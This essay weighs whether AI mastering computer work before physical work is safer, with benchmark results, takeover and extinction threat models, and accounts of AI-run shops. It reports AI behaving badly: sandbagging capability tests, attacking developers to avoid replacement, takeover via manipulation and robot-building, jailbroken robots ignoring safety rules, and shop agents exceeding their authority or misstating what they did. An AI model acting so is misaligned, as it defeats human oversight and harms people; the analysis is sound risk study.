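# Does It Matter Whether AI Masters Software or Physical Manipulation First?

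## What does it mean for software or physical skill to come first?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has learned to do computer work much faster than physical work. The best systems of late 2026 win programming contests and write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, while no robot can reliably tidy a kitchen it has never seen. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether this order is a good thing. An AI that can plan but cannot do physical work may depend on human labour, which could keep it in check. But it may also find ways around that dependence, or speed up AI research so much that nobody has time to prepare. The reverse order, with skilled robots and AI that is still weak at programming and research, has other dangers, including industrial accidents and armies without human soldiers.

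The question reflects a more general idea, that the order in which AI surpasses people at different tasks matters. AI will probably not overtake us at everything at once. It may do so in research one year and in manufacturing or persuasion another, and each change alters the conditions under which the next one arrives. Governments may be able to restrain later advances if AI first becomes good at helping them strike and police agreements, but those advances may come too fast for them if it first becomes good at AI research. *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a short commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that AI need only outdo human experts, without being superhuman, for billions of copies to enter the workforce, and that the upheaval would strain the institutions people would need to manage anything more powerful. I think the general idea is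 hard to dispute, but it leaves open which order is better.

### Two dates and the distance between them

Software-first means that AI can do nearly all computer work before it can do most physical work. Robotics-first means that machines can do most physical work before AI can do most programming, research and other computer work. If S is the date when AI masters computer work and P is the date when it masters physical work, the gap between them is P − S.

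The gap can grow because S comes earlier or because P comes later. Suppose, purely for illustration, that S is 2030 and P is 2034, a gap of four years. The gap becomes seven years if AI masters computer work in 2027 or if robots are delayed until 2037. In the 2027 case, governments and laboratories lose three years of preparation, and the period in which AI still needs human hands begins with systems that people understand less well. In the 2037 case, everyone keeps that preparation time and AI depends on human hands for three more years, but farms and care homes also go three more years without robots. Anyone who argues that a longer gap is safer therefore has to specify which date moves. The same is true of a shorter gap, since speeding up robots to 2031 or delaying software to 2033 would each reduce it to one year, with very different results.

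Neither date will be precise. Someone who counts a robot as able to cook once it has done so in a laboratory will put P years earlier than someone who waits until it can cook in ordinary homes. The line between the two kinds of work is also unclear. A program that opens a valve in a water plant has a physical effect without any manual skill, because a valve, like a motor or a robot hand, is an actuator, meaning any part through which a machine acts on the physical world. Programming a robot is also computer work. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude, Anthropic's AI model, operated an off-the-shelf robot dog on its own and finished the tasks about 20 times faster than the fastest human team.

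### What a robotics-first world would look like

In a robotics-first world, machines would build houses, pick fruit, drive lorries and change hospital beds, while people still wrote the programs, ran the laboratories and designed the next machines. Only parts of this world exist today. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) points out that specialised robots already manufacture goods, drive passengers and patrol battlefields. A driverless taxi can handle rain and cyclists but cannot write code. A factory arm can weld the same seam all day more precisely than a person could, but a simple one would repeat the same motions even if no car were there.

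Today's AI-controlled robots and drones pose the same kinds of danger as heavy machinery and weapons. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robev and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that industrial injuries rose after firms introduced AI-controlled robots. It also describes experiments in which attackers persuaded robots to ignore their safety rules, as people do with chatbots, which could lead a robot to collide with someone. Armed forces have used AI-controlled drones to kill, although fully autonomous military robots were not yet common in combat when the paper was written.

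All of these machines are narrow. Engineers build each one for a single job, usually in surroundings they have studied in advance, whereas robotics-first would require competence across most physical work. Machines could perhaps become that broad without also becoming good at computer work, since animals such as squirrels have superb physical skills but cannot do algebra. But plumbers also read drawings, work out why a boiler keeps failing and explain the bill, so a robot that did the whole of a plumber's job might be most of the way to doing an office job. The robotics-first order is therefore easier to imagine for warehouses, fields and building sites than for the skilled trades.

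### Why software leads

Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find difficult, such as chess, are easy for computers, while tasks that people do without thinking are very hard for them. Moravec argued that sight and movement feel effortless because they have hundreds of millions of years of natural selection behind them, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and so feels like work. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of picking up a glass. A robot has to perceive exactly where the glass is, move its fingertips to that spot and close them around it in the right way.

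The paradox predates modern machine learning and has persisted despite it, in large part because data on movement is scarce. Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read all of it, and no comparable store of recorded movement exists. Goldberg thinks this "100,000-year data gap" understates the problem, because movement is more complex than language and probably needs more data.

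The obvious substitutes all have drawbacks. Online video shows people doing things with their hands, but it does not give the detailed motions, which are hard to recover in three dimensions from a flat picture. Simulation works well for running and backflips but, at the time of Goldberg's interview, had worked poorly for useful handwork. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot like a puppet while a computer records the result, so eight hours of work yield only eight hours of data. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LocoManiLab*, collected 51.5 hours of such demonstrations for simulated humanoid robots, at least ten times as much as any earlier simulated collection they list.

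If one year of reading equals one year of movement, ten thousand operators working eight hours every day would need thirty years to close the gap, while a million robots working day and night would need about five weeks. The shortage is much less severe once many robots are working, which is why Goldberg wants engineers to make robots good enough at one paying job that they collect data as they go. Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting robots already do this.

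Trial and error is also easier in software. A command that copies a file either works or returns an error message, and a programmer can run it again a second later. A robot that closes its fingers on a cup still has to check whether it is holding the cup. Robots also take more work to test. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 58,752 answers from 18 language models and had another model mark them. *RoboDojo* (2026), a test for the AI models that control robot arms, compared ten models in 1,800 trials on physical arms. Someone had to put the objects back before every trial, and three people scored each one. Simulated trials take much less work, but a model that succeeds in simulation can fail on a real table, a problem usually called the "reality gap", which Perlo and colleagues discuss.

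Rodney Brooks, who has built and sold robots for decades, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are collecting the wrong data because it leaves out touch. He notes that the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In the first of two videos he describes from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long, although she can see everything and still has feeling in the rest of her hand. Brooks adds that speech and image recognition could build on a century of technology for recording and transmitting sound and pictures. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, so a robot that learns from video never receives the information on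 which human dexterity depends.

I find this convincing about the hardest handwork, but less so as an explanation of why robots fail today. In *RoboDojo*, the best AI model succeeded in 12.8% of its trials on 18 tasks, which included inserting a charger and putting the cap on a pen. Expert human operators controlling the same arms succeeded every time, without touching the objects with their own hands. The arms were therefore good enough for these tasks, and the software was the limit. It seems that crude grippers can do a great deal of useful work without a human sense of touch, provided that whoever controls them understands the scene.

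### Where both sides stand in late 2026

AI is well ahead on computer work, but it has not reached S. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name reached 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor. The best score rose sixteenfold in about a year, but the best model still falls short of a professional on more than half of the projects.

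*Humanity's First Exam* covers the other end of the scale, with questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, but the five best models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, compared with 90.8% for the individual people who attempted the original questions. The models were less consistent across repeated tries, and the average for the same five fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly on four tries each.

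Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. The share is high partly because 58% of the exam questions include a picture. Still, weak visual perception is a problem for a system that might one day control a robot, and it also appears in the robot tests.

Until recently, specialised models were the main hope for general-purpose robots. These models learn from recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They do well on what they were trained on but badly on anything else. Wang and colleagues tested twelve of them on a simulated humanoid doing household tasks. The best succeeded 80.2% of the time on familiar tasks and 25.2% on new tasks in familiar rooms. When the rooms were also new, no model exceeded 15.5%, though that group had only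 eleven tasks.

Other tests gave similar results. In *X2Real* (2026), one model's success rate dropped from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions differed from those in its training, and success was often close to zero on jobs such as plugging in a charger or turning a screw. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) set tasks that need a little everyday reasoning, such as picking up a partly hidden object, and no model exceeded 30% on any of them. In *RoboDojo*'s simulated tasks, the model that scored best in standard scenes lost 93% of that score when the testers changed the lighting, background, clutter and objects.

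The surprising results of autumn 2026 came from general models, the same ones that write code and answer questions. In July these models still seemed very bad at controlling robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let several of them move a simulated arm directly, and they completed between 0% and 5.5% of simple kitchen tasks. None of them got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. One obstacle was speed, since controlling a walking robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second and the models could issue only one every few seconds.

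By October, a different arrangement was giving very different results. Le Fil Robotique's *OpenRUA* (2026), in a French robotics publication, describes a system that gives a general coding agent access to a robot's standard software and lets it write its own control programs. With no training for the tasks, the agent succeeded 87% of the time on a variant of the benchmark from which Berman and colleagues had adapted their kitchen tasks. Part of that improvement must come from letting the model write programs, which it is good at.

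Anthropic's results also lend some weight to the claim that general AI would soon yield capable robots. On the simulated part of *RoboDojo*, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 64.9%, and its predecessor 27.6%. The best specialised model in July had a success rate of 8.8%, and human experts who steered the simulated arms reached 76%. The comparison is rough, because the specialised models had trained on the benchmark's demonstrations and the general ones work quite differently. But a difference that large is hard to explain by the setup alone.

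General models can still behave alarmingly when they control a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then at the controls of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't indicate how often such things would happen in a home. But the results do show that a model's good judgement in text can fail to carry over when it has to perceive its surroundings itself.

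Humanoid robot shipments are rising, but estimates of how many have shipped differ. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, a rise of 432%. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists other counts for the same six months, from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that put China's shipments above 40,000 and said the sector had moved from small trials to routine use. Even the highest of these figures is tiny beside a world workforce of more than three billion, and the number of robots sold tells us little about how much work they do.

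Hardware has also become much cheaper, at least for research. In *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk*, Plappert (2026) built a setup with an industrial-grade arm, two cameras and equipment for steering the arm by hand for under €5,000, before tax and computing costs. A comparable setup at OpenAI around 2019 cost roughly ten times as much. But Brooks says no one has yet made jointed robot fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial work, and most robot hands in use are still two parallel jaws or a set of suction cups.

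### What would make one order safer?

"Safer" can mean several things, and neither order has to be safer in every sense. One sense is having more time to react between the first clear sign of trouble and the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. Software can spread as fast as it can be downloaded, while a fleet of robots grows only as fast as factories can build them. That seems to favour robotics-first, unless robots are already widespread when the trouble starts.

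Another is the worst harm that an order makes possible, however unlikely. The most extreme case is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the future against humanity's will. One order could cause many more everyday accidents than the other and still be safer if it made takeover much less likely. People who care mostly about injuries and people who care mostly about extinction may therefore disagree about which order is better even if they agree on every fact.

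The leverage people keep also matters, meaning what they can still refuse to do. Electricians, lorry drivers and soldiers have leverage over anyone who needs their work, whether an AI system or the company that owns it. A change that gives people more leverage can also leave them less time to react. In the example above where AI masters computer work in 2027, AI needs people for physical work for seven years instead of four, but people have three fewer years to prepare.

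Finally, people must be able to notice and correct mistakes. Auditability is how well outsiders can establish what a system did and why, and reversibility is how fully, quickly and easily they can undo it. Physical errors tend to be visible and hard to reverse. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a peacekeeping robot that injures a passer-by. The mistake is obvious, but a software update can't heal the wound. Software errors are often easy to miss but easy to reverse once someone finds them, although restoring a backup can't make a leaked secret private again.

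## Does an AI's need for human hands keep people safe?

The usual case for software-first rests on leverage. An AI that can write any program still cannot replace a burnt-out transformer, so somebody has to do it. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler drew a hopeful conclusion from this kind of dependence: machines would probably treat people kindly, because they could not exist without them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, quote Butler at the start of a mathematical study of the question. The modern argument goes roughly like this:

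1. AI runs on chips, electricity and repairs that people supply.
2. An AI that killed or lost those people would soon stop working.
3. Even a hostile AI would want to keep running, so it has a reason to keep people alive.
4. People can withhold their labour from an AI that threatens them, and would do so in time.
5. Robots cannot replace those people until the gap ends.

If all of this is true, people are safe from extermination during the gap and have a good chance of preventing an AI takeover. They would not have this protection if robotics came first. AI would depend on people for programming and research, but it would stop needing them at about the time it became able to plan a takeover. By then, millions of robots might already be at work.

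### Would an AI stop without people?

Today's AI would certainly stop running without people. Jeffrey Heninger, in a 2023 essay for the research group AI Impacts, points out that people run the power stations and make and install replacement parts. The chips last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key firms at each step, and much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads. In Cotra and Lee's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

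It is less clear how soon an AI would stop working. A data centre would fail almost at once without electricity, but it could run for years without new chips. Some people therefore argue that an AI could keep running with no people alive, using equipment they had left behind. Suppose a human-level AI runs on one chip and has a solar panel and two crude robots that it steers remotely. It could scavenge more chips and panels from empty buildings and use one robot to repair the other.

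This reply assumes that a very capable AI needs very little computing, but *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes the best systems as needing expensive chips from one dominant supplier and large data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. It adds that this dependence would shrink if capable AI needed fewer resources. Making programs run on less hardware is computer work, so an AI that had mastered computer work could reduce its need for people without any progress in robotics. But the two robots would still have to be good at repairs, and in *RoboDojo* the best model controlling physical arms failed nearly nine times in ten.

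### What if the AI does not care whether it survives?

The threat of mutual ruin deters an AI only if it minds being ruined, and an AI without long-term goals might not. The AI Impacts essay answers that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power or kill anyone, since the usual explanation for that behaviour is that power helps with almost any long-term goal. Heninger accepts that an AI might still commit what he calls murder-suicide, as some people do.

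An AI could also care about its future and attack anyway. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest that an AI that knows its developers will replace it might act against them even if it is unsure of success, because waiting would gain it nothing. An overconfident AI might also attack. If it wrongly believed it could run the electricity grid without people, it would have no reason to hold back, and its attack would kill people even though it still needed them.

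Even so, an AI that depends on people would have difficulty killing everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, led a team that looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, so it would have to keep working after society had collapsed. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down public arguments about AI risk into their steps, records a similar argument from one optimist, who reasons that AI that cannot maintain itself would fail along with civilisation, and some people would survive both.

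This reasoning applies less well to one of Vermeer's scenarios. A few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. These gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The AI could have people make them while the factories still had staff, and the heating would continue without workers. But the AI would have to hide a huge industrial operation from international monitors.

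The need for human hands therefore protects people fairly well against extinction. It makes killing everyone a bad plan for most AIs that want to keep operating, and makes it difficult for the rest.

### Why takeover is different from extinction

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" can mean the death of every human being, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause such a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing all real influence over its long-term future, with no realistic way to get it back. People might still be alive and even prosperous in that state.

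An AI could take over without being able to do physical work, just as a dictator can rule without being able to run a power station. Rulers have always depended on the people they rule, and they stay in power as long as most people keep working and enough people enforce orders. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at the research organisation METR, argues in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that AI systems would have to be able to manage without people before killing the last of them, or they would destroy themselves too. But she thinks they might take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while people still did key physical tasks. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect that a rogue AI that still needed human labour could gain power by influencing leaders, paying people or breaking into infrastructure.

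A takeover would also weaken the protection against extinction, because an AI in charge could have people build the robots that replace them. Alexey Turchin describes one such route in a forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. An AI first gains power in a single country through manipulation and human allies. It then has robots build more robots, which Turchin guesses might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. It attacks the rest of the world only after that, using engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. The building stage is the most dangerous for the AI, since other countries could discover the factories and bomb them.

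An AI that faced no such opposition could take much longer. In a reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI that had gained lasting control could wait billions of years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who put human extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five. If Dalrymple is right, people could be unable to use AI's need for them as leverage during most of the years that it still needs them.

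An AI takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone and would kill about half of all living people on average. An AI might spare people to keep human allies during a transition, but a weaker AI might have to kill more people to be sure of winning. An AI that had mastered software but not physical manipulation would need allies and would also be relatively weak, so it is hard to know which effect would be larger.

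### How well would an AI treat the people it needs?

Butler expected kindness, which is more than survival. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, tests that hope with a model in which people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without people. An AI that cares nothing for people gains only the remaining fraction, 1 − θ, from their cooperation, so it will never give up more than that share of the resources to get it. If people need a share x to be as well off as they were before AI, trade can leave both sides better off only when

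x < 1 − θ.

The share that keeps people able to work must also be below 1 − θ. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's example formula, people would need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before. Once the AI could produce 80% of its output alone, it would offer people at most a fifth of them. It would still need people, but they would be worse off than if nobody had built it.

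Even an AI that depended completely on people might treat them badly. If it had nearly all the bargaining power, it would give them only enough to keep them working or what they could get without a deal, whichever was more. Mohseni also notes that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

Lo and Zhao reach a somewhat more hopeful result by treating AI systems as competing populations. Systems that share code and hardware can all fail together, and people then decide which ones to restart. If people favour the systems that have helped them, helpful AI spreads, even though no AI in the model plans to be kind. This happens only if people judge accurately enough which systems were helpful and AI does not become too good at restarting itself. In the model, AI that cannot restart itself at all cannot drive the human population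 to zero, because a shrinking population also weakens the AI. This supports the argument about extinction, though the help that survives may be too little to stop the population from declining.

Some people go further and say that AI will always need us. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that people are not the best solution to almost any problem a superintelligence might have. Someone who wanted varied advice, for example, could get more variety from many different AI minds than from humans. That seems right about the distant future, but it doesn't address the gap between AI mastering software and mastering physical manipulation. An AI may have to use an inferior solution for years if the better one does not exist yet.

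### How many people would have to cooperate?

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain its power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and construct buildings to put them in. Ability alone is not enough, because if people still did the repairs at power stations, even a very capable AI might be unable to build and deploy robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without the last few workers.

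Cotra and Lee discuss several weaker milestones that would arrive earlier. These depend on how many people a given AI population needs, and whether they must be experts or could be anyone willing to follow instructions. Cotra imagines a thousand unskilled people wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. This would be the purest form of AI-directed human labour, since the AI would supply all the knowledge and the people would do only the physical work.

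Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, which may be too low if the arrangement has to last. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) reports an estimate by the science fiction writer Charles Stross that modern technology needs between 100 million and one billion people. A longer extract in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* explains why the number is so large: civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, and a trade with only 500 experts still has to train 20 new ones a year. An AI that could teach or direct beginners would need far fewer.

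Cotra thinks the danger changes once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because it might then find enough who would help willingly or under threat. The table shows what happens as the number needed falls, assuming a world population of eight billion and supposing, for illustration, that one worker in 10,000 would report a secret AI project to the authorities.

| People the AI needs | Share of humanity | Expected reports | People in the world per job |
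|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.6% | 5,000 | 160 |
| 500,000 | 0.006% | 50 | 16,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.00006% | 0.5 | 1.6 million |

An AI that needed 50 million workers would depend on something like the existing world economy, including most of its trade. It could not keep its plans secret or guard everyone. If it needed only 5,000 workers, there would be about a 60% chance that nobody reported it. At $50,000 per worker, the annual wage bill would drop from $2.5 trillion to $250 million, which a medium-sized company could pay.

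Even in the first row, where the AI needs 50 million people, more than 99% of humanity is of no practical use to it, apart from those who feed, teach and nurse the workers. The argument that AI must keep people alive therefore applies only to some people, and to fewer of them as the number of workers it needs falls.

The workers' skills matter as much as their number. If the 5,000 were the only engineers who understood a certain machine, they could stop everything by refusing to work. But if anyone with an earpiece could do the job, the AI would have over a million possible replacements for each of them.

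Lee does not believe thousands of people would be enough. In the debate with Cotra, he lists jobs such as mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawling through narrow spaces to connect them. Robots might do 99% of each job, but someone would have to be there for the last 1%, and the jobs are all over the world, so a mine in Chile would need a worker in Chile. Lee is unsure whether the total is in the millions or the hundreds of millions. He also doubts that AI would need only a thousand workers for long, because it could then replace them with poor robots that broke down every week and keep repairing the robots.

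If Lee is right, the number is unlikely to fall suddenly, since each mine and cable route is a separate problem. But scattered workers may find it harder to act together than 5,000 people in one town would. A miner in Chile who receives instructions by phone may not know that an AI wrote them, or what the ore is for.

### Would people refuse in time?

An AI would have trouble hiding its progress towards self-sufficiency. The AI Impacts essay argues that people could much more easily discover an AI making chips or maintaining its own grid than one lying about its aims. But people might see this progress and approve of it. Cotra expects AI companies and chip factories to automate their own work as soon as they can, because automation would make production faster and cheaper. A commentary in Live Science notes that large numbers of people already build the server farms, chip factories and power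 supplies that a growing AI would want.

Tests of what AI can do may not give much warning either. In Mohseni's model, if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI gains by doing badly on the test, even if it means no harm. This holds when hiding its ability is easy enough and capable AIs are not too common. Mohseni therefore advises monitoring both what AI can do and how much of its labour, chips and power still requires humans. Cotra wants someone to map the whole production chain and count the people in it each year. The forum post *You are Underestimating The Likelihood* suggests watching for the first fully automated data centre that can run without a global supply chain.

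People who did become alarmed would then have to act together. Mohseni finds that workers have no leverage if the AI can get the same thing from another group. If Chilean miners refuse to sell it copper but Australian miners keep selling, the AI loses very little. People who control something with no substitute, such as the most advanced chips, do have leverage, but they might use that leverage only for their own benefit.

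Refusing to work for an AI also gets harder with time. Bengio and colleagues warn that a deal with a self-preserving AI would probably last only until the AI was able to take over. People's labour gives them the most power early on, when the AI still seems harmless and few see a reason to stop working. By the time the danger is obvious, robots may be doing much of the work that people could have refused to do.

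By then people may also depend on the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence as one reason an off switch might not be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the researcher Dan Hendrycks's warning that AI agents could make themselves essential to power grids and financial systems. Cutting off a data centre's electricity works within hours, but the same machines may be handling hospital records and payments. Refusing to make new chips would hurt far fewer people at first, but the AI could run for years on the chips it already had.

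## Can an AI without a body get physical work done by paying or persuading people?

An AI agent, meaning a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, can already get physical work done by hiring people online to drive cars, move objects and meet other people. The people it hires can also tell it what they sense, such as whether a food delivery smells bad. Krook (2026) therefore argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that earlier researchers were wrong to treat physical crime by AI as a problem for the age of advanced robots.

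If Krook is right, relying on people for physical work restrains an AI only when those people realise what they are working for and refuse. So far, AI has hired staff and kept shops open, but often badly, and mostly with its owners' money and legal identity.

### From a plan to a finished job

To get a wall in another city painted, an AI needs money, a painter, a clear description of the job, a way to check the result and a way to pay.

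Payment is the hardest step for an AI to complete without a human. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot hold a bank account in its own name, and banks must check the identity of account holders. Krook explains that an agent can hire people on Fiverr or Upwork, websites where people sell services by the job, only after a user has given it card details or a login. It can then message workers, fill in forms and pay without help. The identity check therefore happens at the start and identifies the user. If the agent later orders something the user never wanted, the order looks like any other from that customer.

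Finding a painter is easier, but it can still go wrong. Luna, an AI that manages a real shop in San Francisco, tried to hire one in Afghanistan while working through the country menu on a contractor website, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Luna also mentions suppliers who stopped replying and tools that didn't work in *On Running a Real Business*, its own account from its thirteenth day of trading.

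Explaining the job and checking it are both hard because the AI is not there and has to rely on photographs and what the worker tells it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article in which Luna repeatedly notices an electrical cover built into the shop floor, mistakes it for a loose coaster and asks an employee to remove it. An employee standing next to the cover can correct the mistake, but a stranger hired for one afternoon might not bother, or might claim to have finished a job they never did.

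Payment leaves a record, and a bank can block a transfer that looks like fraud. Workers also have good reason not to start a job if they doubt that an anonymous customer will pay, and they can ask questions or call the police if the instructions seem strange.

Small failure rates add up over the five steps. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds 59% of the time, and if each works 80% of the time, only 33%. An AI can try again after a failure, but every attempt costs money and leaves one more person who may remember the request.

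### What happened when AI ran real shops?

Running a shop tests most of these steps every day. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the lunchroom of the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of businesses to see what goes wrong. Andon Labs then opened two businesses of its own, Luna's shop and a Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona. The finances below for Luna's shop come from an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes, and those for the café come from Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, and Tuutti (2026), *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

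| Trial | What the AI had | How the money went | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase, 2025 | One Claude model and a small office shop | Lost money over time | Stocked the shelves |
| Project Vend, second phase, 2025 | Newer Claude models, better tools, machines in three cities | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Stocked the shelves, checked each purchase, settled disputes |
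| Andon Market, San Francisco, from spring 2026 | $100,000, a company credit card and a three-year lease | $60,000 left by September | Signed the lease, served customers, approved large purchases |
| Stockholm café, from April 2026 | $21,000 | $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 spent by mid-May; still unprofitable in November | Prepared the food and served it |

The early agents lost money largely because customers could talk them into bad deals. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff, and that they often put pleasing customers ahead of earning money. Anthropic's employees got Claude to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. When The Wall Street Journal put a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the AI to give away its entire stock. The newspaper ended the test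 after three weeks, as Wilkins reported for Futurism.

Anthropic fixed much of this with better models and more set procedures. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

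The agents also broke or nearly broke rules they did not know about or did not think to check. The chief executive and the shopkeeper were ready to fix the price of a large quantity of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper offered another employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was well below California's minimum wage.

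Mona's mistakes had more to do with memory and with not knowing the café. In its first week of ordering, it bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to an Andon Labs account that Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, and Landymore reports that it bought 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of that text, Mona forgets placing it.

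This is a poor record of running a shop, but a better one of employing people. Mona arranged the café's electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff on LinkedIn. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. The people it hired then came to work and made coffee.

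The San Francisco shop's workers were not relying on the AI alone, though. Fortune notes that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. The law required a human to sign the lease, although Luna told a reporter that it had signed it. Andon Labs staff still approve significant purchases, Moneywise reports. Luna's best-known act as a manager, dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, also needed human help. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, writes that Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

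The shop's workers also use their own judgement. Felix Carson, a clerk, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI kept a checklist. When Luna asks him to look for something in the back, he sometimes ignores the request because he doesn't want to leave customers unattended. He still calls Luna a "decent manager", particularly when someone needs time off.

An AI acting without its owner's knowledge would have none of this support. It would need its own source of money, a human name to put on every contract, and workers who trusted it without a company to guarantee their wages. Tuutti reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of them Mona's computing costs match or exceed the revenue. These losses do not prove that such an AI could never find the money. Small shops are hard for people to run too, and an AI could probably earn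 more from freelance computer work, which it does much better, than from selling soft drinks. It might also steal money by breaking into accounts.

### How much do websites for hiring humans prove?

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can advertise jobs for people to do. Krook lists several, including taking a photograph, attending a meeting, tasting a food product and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti. In February 2026 an agent advertised for someone to meet its user, David, outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

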